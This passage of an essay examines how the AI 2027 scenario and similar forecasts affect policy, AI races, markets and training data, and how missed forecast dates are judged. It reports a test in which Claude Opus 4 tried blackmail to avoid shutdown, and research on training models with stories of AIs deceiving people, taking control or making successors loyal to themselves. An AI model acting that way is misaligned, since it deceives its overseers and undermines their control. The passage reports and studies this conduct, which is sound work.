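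Dated drafts of bills would be more useful still. If a bill gained a clause on reporting internal AI research a week after its author attended an exercise, the timing would at least suggest a connection, especially if the wording matched something in the briefing papers. But a document in an office does not show that anyone acted on it. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in September a program that one of Jeffries's staff had built with AI generated a memo about Coxon's resignation. The memo recommended hearings and oversight "rather than a bill". A historian who found it might think it explained the party's caution, but Jeffries's office says that he did not know about the program and never used its material. On 13 September he said publicly that lawmakers must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

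The AI Futures Project could produce stronger evidence itself. If more congressional offices applied to join its exercises than it had room for, it could choose among them at random. Months later, someone who did not know which offices had taken part could compare the bills that all the applicants had sponsored and the questions they had asked at hearings. Interested offices are more likely both to attend an exercise and to support a bill, but with random selection, the offices that missed out would be just as interested as those that took part.

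## How a scenario can encourage the race it warns about

A scenario that reaches powerful people can also push them in the wrong direction. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027* when he said that an American pause in AI development could leave the country subject to Chinese AI. Someone with that fear may respond to a warning about a race by trying harder to win it.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to cause what it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a bank run. Depositors hear a rumour that a healthy bank is in trouble and rush to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of that money out, so it cannot pay everyone and collapses. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to prevent what it predicts, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another route.

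A scenario that warns of a race is meant to prevent it, but it can cause it instead. In the earlier game between two companies, a company will pause if it thinks its rival is 70% likely to pause, but will race if it puts the chance at 60%. A story about ruthless competitors could lower both companies' estimates from 70% to 60%, starting a race that neither intended.

### Reasons for governments to hurry

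The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. It makes governments more fearful and suspicious of each other, and leaves less room to discuss how to manage the technology. It may also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety to save time. They wanted researchers to present AI as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and it is hard to test because governments that are already rivals will talk about races anyway.

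A letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 shows how a reasonable warning can lead to a race. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted most of it, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The letter told President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. It asked him to support American research. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first had only $6,000 to spend on materials. British research and America's entry into the war later did much more to expand the programme.

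The German army had given up on building a bomb by 1942. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

*Situational Awareness* (2024) openly urged the United States to stay ahead in AI. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He wanted companies to protect their research from Chinese spies and build their largest data centres in the United States or allied democracies. He also expected the American government to take charge of the work in a project like the Manhattan Project.

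Aschenbrenner presented an American lead over China as a safety measure. He thought the United States would have to rush if it led by only a month or two, but with a lead of a year or two it could slow down at the most dangerous stage and offer China a deal. This argument assumes that China won't speed up in response and that American leaders will be willing to use up their lead by slowing down. If either assumption is wrong, the United States reaches the dangerous stage sooner and with no extra time to be careful.

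*Situational Awareness* reached people close to power. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's, but that doesn't show he influenced it, because the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common and the commission had been worried about Chinese technology for years.

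An official could finish *AI 2027* remembering mainly that China steals the best American model and stays only two months behind, even though the scenario does not recommend racing and racing kills nearly everyone in one of its endings. The reviewer in *Inference Magazine* doubted that AI would give one country a decisive advantage, but thought the perception that it could might be enough to set off an arms race. He also objected to the scene in which American officials are "jubilant" about their chance to beat China. He thought real governments would be frightened, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may do something desperate.

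The reviewer compared *AI 2027* with an essay by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. By his account, Russell wanted the United States to threaten or even start a war before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and then create a world government. The reviewer thinks this would have caused enormous suffering, and that similar stories about AI make bad outcomes more likely. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Russell was recommending a policy and Kokotajlo and colleagues were not.

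The scenario may look even worse to Chinese officials. In the happier ending, the Chinese Communist Party gives way to pro-democracy protests, and the United States controls the resulting world government. Both endings destroy the Chinese state, so an official who took the story seriously might conclude that China must not fall behind. A version in which the Chinese government survives a slowdown would have given that official more reason to want one. *AI 2040*, with its negotiated deal, comes closer to this.

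### Pitch decks and excuses

The clearest effect of *Situational Awareness* was financial. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The fund invests in companies likely to gain from the growth of AI, such as suppliers of chips and power. *Situational Awareness* warned about the dangers of superintelligence, but it also helped Aschenbrenner raise money for companies building towards it.

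Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that a similar criticism of *AI 2027* keeps him up at night a bit. He said AI companies might put the scenario in their presentations to investors, then use the money to go faster. They might also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, by saying "But China!" or pointing to a competitor who cares less about safety.

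His first defence is that the companies are looking for reasons to do what they already want to do, and would find another justification without *AI 2027*. He therefore doubts that the scenario makes much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. OpenAI was already using competition with China as an argument before the scenario came out, which supports his view. In March 2025, three weeks before publication, it told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies could not train on copyrighted material. It also asked for relief from state AI laws.

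However, *AI 2027* may be more useful to an AI company seeking investment than the company's own claims are. Investors know that a chief executive who says superintelligence is near may be trying to sell them shares. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and thinks its plans could end in disaster, so they have less reason to suspect him of promoting the company. His warning could therefore make them more confident that the technology will be powerful, even if they ignore what he says about the danger. No public investor presentation appears to cite *AI 2027*, but companies rarely publish these presentations, so this is only weak evidence that they don't cite it to investors.

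The defence also applies only to people who have already made up their minds. Officials and investors who have not yet decided how seriously to take superintelligence could change their plans after reading about it. Vance, for example, still seemed undecided about a pause.

This defence is also in some tension with the hope that *AI 2027* will do good. If companies could easily replace the scenario with another excuse, perhaps the public could have learned about the danger from another warning. Kokotajlo can answer that the companies already knew the arguments while most people did not, so the scenario changes more minds outside the companies than inside them. That is plausible, but the benefit then depends on what people outside the companies do, and they have much less power over AI development.

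His second defence is that the benefits are worth the risk, because people cannot avoid a danger they don't know about. He compared the situation to a bus heading for a cliff. He said it would be silly to tell the passengers not to mention the cliff in case the driver hits the accelerator, when the best hope is to get the driver to brake.

This is a good argument against silence, but a bus has only one driver, who will die with everyone else if it goes over the edge. The AI race has several drivers, and some of them doubt there is a cliff and think whoever reaches the edge first will win a prize. Telling them how close they are might make some brake and others accelerate. In September 2026, for example, the heads of four AI developers supported pacing, while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

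Kokotajlo also had options besides publishing *AI 2027* as it was or saying nothing. For example, he could have published a plan with it, without making the scenario less accurate. He could also have written a version in which China was far behind, but he would have considered that version less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a forecaster.

### Leaving out human choice

Saffron Huang, the Anthropic researcher who accused *AI 2027* of making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, explained her criticism in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica Dai of Reboot, a publication about technology and society. They agreed that forecasters are part of the world they describe, so their predictions can change what happens. Huang thinks the scenario's emphasis on its authors' credentials and research makes its events look inevitable to people who have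 not thought much about AI. Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, similarly called it a thriller "crafted to look like science".

Huang also thinks the story hides the decisions people would have to make. In *AI 2027*, AI spreads through the economy almost by itself, whereas real employers would have to decide to replace their staff. The scenario's safety researchers hand much of their work to AI systems without enough checks, even though they are the people most afraid that such systems will turn against humans. Huang studies the effects of AI on society, but said she found nothing in the scenario about what she could do.

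When the scenario does reach a decision, ten people vote on it, and changing two votes makes the difference between human extinction and a future in which humanity expands into space. Huang found this a bleak message for everyone without a vote, and thought the authors had underrated coordination between institutions. The happier ending depends on luck, technical work and, in the authors' words, "virtuous people winning power struggles". Huang contrasted this with climate policy, in which agreements to reduce emissions are central.

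Her other complaint, about mixed signals, is similar to the charge of false certainty. She asked why the authors drew one precise line for AI progress if their stated uncertainty allowed many others. Dai added that if an event doesn't happen on time, the authors can say the general trend was still right.

Huang and Dai described two ways in which a prediction like this could come true because people believe it. Investors may fund a technology because they expect it to succeed, and that funding can then make it succeed. A government that assumes a rival wants to escalate may interpret everything the rival does as escalation and respond in a way that gives the rival a reason to escalate. Both would make a race more likely without anyone planning one.

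They would have preferred a story that marked its turning points and explained what a company or government could have done differently at each one. Readers could then explore different branches and see the effects of their choices, as participants in the authors' exercises do. Dai thought it would be a good result if a reader became alarmed and wrote to a member of Congress. She also credited the scenario with showing a path to its conclusion, which a bare probability on a prediction market does not.

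According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doubted he would influence companies or governments much. He thought recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default, and he preferred a broad public discussion to relying on a few powerful people. Huang thinks he underestimates his influence, and asked why he had not waited and published the scenario and the recommendations together.

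That would have meant a long wait, since *AI 2040: Plan A* came out 15 months after *AI 2027*. By then, some of the events in the first scenario would have been in the past. The authors could have included a short list of measures much sooner. But the public debate would have started later, and readers might have treated the forecast as an advertisement for the policies attached to it.

It is less clear that *AI 2027* makes people give up. Huang mentioned a friend in AI safety who found it depressing, but one person's reaction doesn't show how most readers responded. People who feel helpless may also still intend to act, as the household survey about *The Day After* found.

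Resignation could also help a race, though the effect is hard to see, because readers who give up do not oppose AI development when they otherwise might have. Others may speed it up by preparing for what they think is inevitable. Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, gives the example of a business owner who believes that AI will replace 80% of the workforce, and so reorganises the company and dismisses most of the staff. The prediction then comes true at that company, whether or not AI could have done the employees' jobs.

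### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

Investors can react to a story within hours. On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The displaced workers spend less and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

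The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1.04%. Shares in DoorDash, a delivery company Citrini had named as a likely loser, fell 6.6%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*. Visa, Mastercard and several other companies in the memo also fell significantly. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

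But the memo was only one possible cause. TheStreet Pro's *More than Citrini beyond cybersecurity and what to do now* notes that much of the financial media blamed uncertainty over President Trump's tariffs, though its writer thought fear of AI did more damage. IBM fell about 13%, one of the largest drops, although Citrini had not mentioned the company. heise online's *Nervous stock markets* suggests that a statement from Anthropic may have been responsible.

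The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, according to *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026). It ended the two days only about 0.25% lower. IBM recovered by 3% but was still down more than 10%, so one of the largest lasting losses was at a company that Citrini's scenario didn't mention. To isolate Citrini's effect, researchers could compare the companies it named with similar companies it left out. The fall in DoorDash's shares suggests that they might find an effect, but one company is not enough to estimate how large the effect is.

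Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal. It pointed out that there were 11% more job advertisements for software engineers than a year earlier. It also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would raise demand for computing power until AI cost more than people for some tasks. Investors therefore had a detailed counterargument within days, which readers of *AI 2027* mostly lacked.

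The Citrini case is at most weak evidence that a scenario can help AI companies raise money. Investors sold shares in businesses that AI might harm, and the wider fall in share prices also hurt some large technology companies. But the memo suggested that the owners of AI computing power would receive much of the gain, so an investor who believed it might sell DoorDash and buy shares in a company that makes AI. If many investors did so, the memo's warning about AI agents would help fund their development.

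### Scenarios in AI training data

Scenarios can also become training data for AI systems. Companies train language models on text from the internet, including stories in which AI deceives people and takes control. Some researchers fear that a model could learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary internet text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the third and fourth on the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in the third version's documents misbehaved, while those in the fourth's behaved well.

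The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations, some based on *AI 2027*. In one of these, an AI had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The first column of results is for situations that the artificial documents covered, and the second is for situations the researchers left out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread.

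| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, which did not extend to new situations. The effect disappeared after the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and safe. The model trained on the extra documents then chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect did last in some other versions, where the researchers added the documents only near the end of the initial training.

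The much lower rates in the second row suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed most text about AI, not just warnings and frightening fiction, so we can't tell from this result which kind of writing was responsible. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so chance could explain part of a six-point difference, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones.

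One scenario is also much smaller than the text that produced these effects. The researchers added about 5 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, during the main stage of training. A 50,000-token scenario would be one hundred-thousandth of that. Articles and online discussions about *AI 2027* would add more text, but some of it would be criticism and jokes.

Anthropic has blamed such stories for a real model's behaviour. In a 2025 test, its Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later said it believed the cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Silicon Canals (2026) first reported this as proven, then corrected its article in October because it was only the researchers'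 preferred hypothesis. *AI 2027* cannot have been responsible, because Anthropic had collected the model's training data by March 2025, before the scenario came out.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its models' behaviour, even though the stories were very different from the tests. Tice and colleagues found a similar effect, and the documents that helped often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a scenario writer would not have to leave out the danger. Developers can also add such stories to the training data themselves, without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings.

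Kokotajlo takes this concern much less seriously than the one about investors. He told Sun that if an AI would take over because its developers forgot to remove frightening stories from its training data, they built it so badly that something else would probably go wrong. He compared this to finding raccoons living in a rocket's machinery, where the engineers should remove them but the astronauts still shouldn't board.

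He is right that nobody should trust a system whose safety depends on what was left out of its training data. But companies may release such a system anyway, and *AI 2027* itself describes developers who continue despite warning signs. In that case, removing harmful text would still lower the risk a little. Developers could easily leave one scenario out of their training data, and the public could still read it.

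## What happens to a warning when its date passes

A scenario tied to a date can lose its influence just because time passes. The year in the title of *AI 2027* gave journalists something to report and let anyone compare the story with events as they happened. It also made the scenario easy to dismiss, because if 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will conclude from the title alone that the authors were wrong.

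### The most likely year and the median

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year (their mode), but their medians were somewhat later. The mode and the median often differ when a distribution is skewed, meaning it stretches further in one direction than the other. Forecasts of new technology are usually skewed, because an invention can't arrive in the past but may take decades longer than expected. The table shows a hypothetical example.

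| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 25% | 33% |
| 2028 | 15% | 48% |
| 2029 | 11% | 59% |
| 2030 | 8% | 67% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 15% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for the AI's arrival is 2027, but the median is early 2029. The forecaster could therefore honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking the AI is twice as likely to arrive later or not at all.

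If 2027 passes without the predicted event, the forecaster has to remove the first two rows and divide the rest by 0.67 so they add up to 100% again. The chance for 2028 rises from 15% to 22%, and the median moves to the end of 2030. The original forecast already implied this shift, though a critic may see it as moving the goalposts. The forecaster may also become less sure of the date because, as a reply from the AI Futures Project explains, slower progress spreads the uncertainty over more years in the long right tail.

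*AI 2027* used the same approach for other parts of its story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team chose what seemed most likely for the timing, the government's involvement and whether the AI would be misaligned. They then had to add details they considered unlikely. He recalls giving the AI's exact goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Scoring a quiet year

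The Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a standard way to score such forecasts. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then:

score = (p − o)²

When a predicted event doesn't happen in the given year, the forecast's score is the square of the probability it gave that year, and lower scores are better. A 25% forecast scores 0.25², or 0.0625. A 50% forecast scores 0.25, and a 100% forecast scores 1, the worst possible score. People who judge *AI 2027* by its title treat it as a 100% forecast, which makes its error look 16 times as large as that of a 25% forecast.

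A good score for one quiet year is weak evidence of skill. A sceptic who gave 2% would score 0.0004, which is even better. Suppose a reader initially trusts the forecaster and the sceptic equally. A quiet year is 0.98/0.75, or about 1.3, times as likely under the sceptic's forecast, so the reader should now give the sceptic 57% of their trust. If the AI had arrived, the odds would have moved to 12.5 to 1 in the forecaster's favour. A quiet 2027 should therefore count only slightly against the people who thought 2027 likely. Testing whether a forecaster's 25% is well calibrated would require many such forecasts, about a quarter of which should come true.

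### How the press postponed the end of the world

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication, and *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He and Lifland moved their medians later over the following months. The table gives their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

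| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland had corrected errors in the team's forecasting model. He was also responding to a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools.

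In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his date as "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus took this as an admission that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled.

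Marcus was right that the authors now expected AGI later. But he also declared that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term and never had been. That term ends in January 2029, and a median forecast of 2030 leaves a good chance of AGI before then. Marcus had criticised the scenario for making one future seem too certain, and his own claim had a similar fault.

In January 2026 more news outlets covered the story after the team published a new forecasting model. Qubit's Hungarian headline was *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), or "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed". The American magazine *Inc* wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although in the scenario's race ending the AI kills people in 2030. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a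 Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, also announced in its headline that the end was coming later, but its text explained that 2027 was only the most likely date and that some of the team expected later ones.

The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident about 2027. It objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old mode (the most likely year) with a new prediction based on median estimates. Some had also attributed Lifland's estimates to Kokotajlo, because the model's website displayed Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, but a reader who compared the scenario's December 2027 date for superintelligence with the 2034 that Qubit reported would have seen a delay of more than six years.

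Kokotajlo and colleagues are partly to blame for this confusion. They admit that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Their note on the scenario's home page explaining that 2027 was their mode is dated 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the title began circulating.

### Grading the scenario

A scenario with many dated claims can also be graded on its pace, which is more useful than a verdict of right or wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

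The predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, which is about 19% of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. One exception was the leading company's advantage over its competitors, which was three to nine months in the scenario. The team thought the real gap between the top American companies was at most two months.

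The team put the overall pace at roughly 65%. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the team averaged the categories instead.

In the scenario, the takeoff (the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence) runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end 49 months after publication, in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

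In August 2026 the team raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. But the team had also stopped counting some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which the scenario had predicted badly. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but because of that change, the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself show that events were catching up with the scenario. The scenario had also made new errors. China had apparently not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey showed much less public attention to AI than predicted.

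The authors assigned both grades themselves. A single percentage also may not show why a prediction failed. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that a very low score for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from the team lowering its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, and less from slow growth since then.

### The return to 2027

The team moved its dates earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would give up all its human software engineers before it gave up AI for programming. The forecasts changed partly because the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every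 four months, faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle from three years to one, a change based on his judgement, not a measurement.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a forecast based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, the amount of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If today's uplift is u, it doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then:

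months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give a date about 21 months after August 2026, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on u, and the evidence about u was poor. A METR study had found a figure as low as 1.04, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff had estimated about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a u of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and a u of 4 gives September 2027.

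The AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slow down, a missed date won't count against the forecasts. This could become a convenient excuse, but the project at least stated the condition in advance. Someone will still have to judge how much of any delay was deliberate.

Within six weeks, Kokotajlo abandoned the estimate he had given the Senate, a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. On 5 November METR published a report based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

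Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that would let a company do better research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. METR's figures imply that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. As of early December 2026, these appear to be the team's latest forecasts.

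The evidence for this change is incomplete. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report because it considered them commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI published richer data that month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. He says that between June and October the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. Even if these objections are all sound, Anthropic could still be accelerating, since it may differ from OpenAI.

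The new forecasts also put the authors at risk of a larger error. If AI that can do all white-collar work doesn't arrive before 2028, a forecaster who gave it 35% will have a Brier score of about 0.12, and one who gave it 65% will have a score of about 0.42. Their opponents have made dated claims too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. Readers may disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face already counts as scary, so they may still disagree about whether this forecast was right after its deadline passes.

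### False alarms about tornadoes and ice

People who fear that a missed date will discredit later warnings often cite the story of the boy who cried wolf. Weather forecasters have the same worry, and researchers have tested it because weather warnings are frequent and their outcomes are known.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. After controlling for other influences on casualties, they estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This suggests that people who have heard many false alarms are slower to take shelter. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe what people did, and areas with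 many false alarms may differ in ways they didn't control for.

Survey results are less worrying. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four surveys. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were. What people report may differ from what they do, so these results don't refute the study of casualties, but they cast doubt on the idea that residents keep an accurate count of false alarms.

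*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, describes an experiment on how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice over a series of simulated winter nights. Treatment cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and the rate of false alarms in that advice differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and participants' willingness to follow the advice.

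Good advice can include many false alarms. Suppose a town can treat its roads for $1,000 a night, and a frost on untreated roads costs it $6,000. Over 12 nights with a 25% chance of frost, treating every night costs $12,000, while never treating costs an average of $18,000. The town should treat the roads every time, even though an average of nine of the 12 treatments will be unnecessary. In the same way, a government could be right to prepare for a 25% chance of superintelligence in 2027 even if it doesn't arrive that year.

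AI warnings would probably also benefit from stating a probability. A probability printed next to the year on the cover of *AI 2027* would have been harder for journalists to miss than one in a footnote. But LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw a probability every night and then learned what happened, so they had many opportunities to find out what 25% means, while a reader of *AI 2027* sees only one outcome.

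The findings about repeated false alarms are harder to apply. Superintelligence has never arrived, so nobody can calculate how often warnings about it are false. People may judge a warning by the record of other AI forecasters or of past technology scares. One group's missed date may therefore damage the credibility of others. A tornado warning also expires within hours, but if 2027 passes without superintelligence, the danger in 2028 would be just as great or greater.

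Acting on an AI warning could also require a larger sacrifice. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, but a pause in AI development could cost companies billions of dollars. Officials who imposed a pause and later decided it had been unnecessary would have much more reason to resent the next warning. So far hardly anyone has made such a sacrifice because of *AI 2027*, but Krishnan reportedly still felt misled.

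Neither the tornado study nor the road experiment covers a date that moves later and then back again, as 2027 did. Someone who stopped listening when Marcus announced the postponement may not believe the forecast of November 2026, even if the evidence for it is better. In the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He advises people to prepare for one but also to have a plan that still works if 2027 passes without one. An official who adopts measures on that basis could defend them without insisting on the date.
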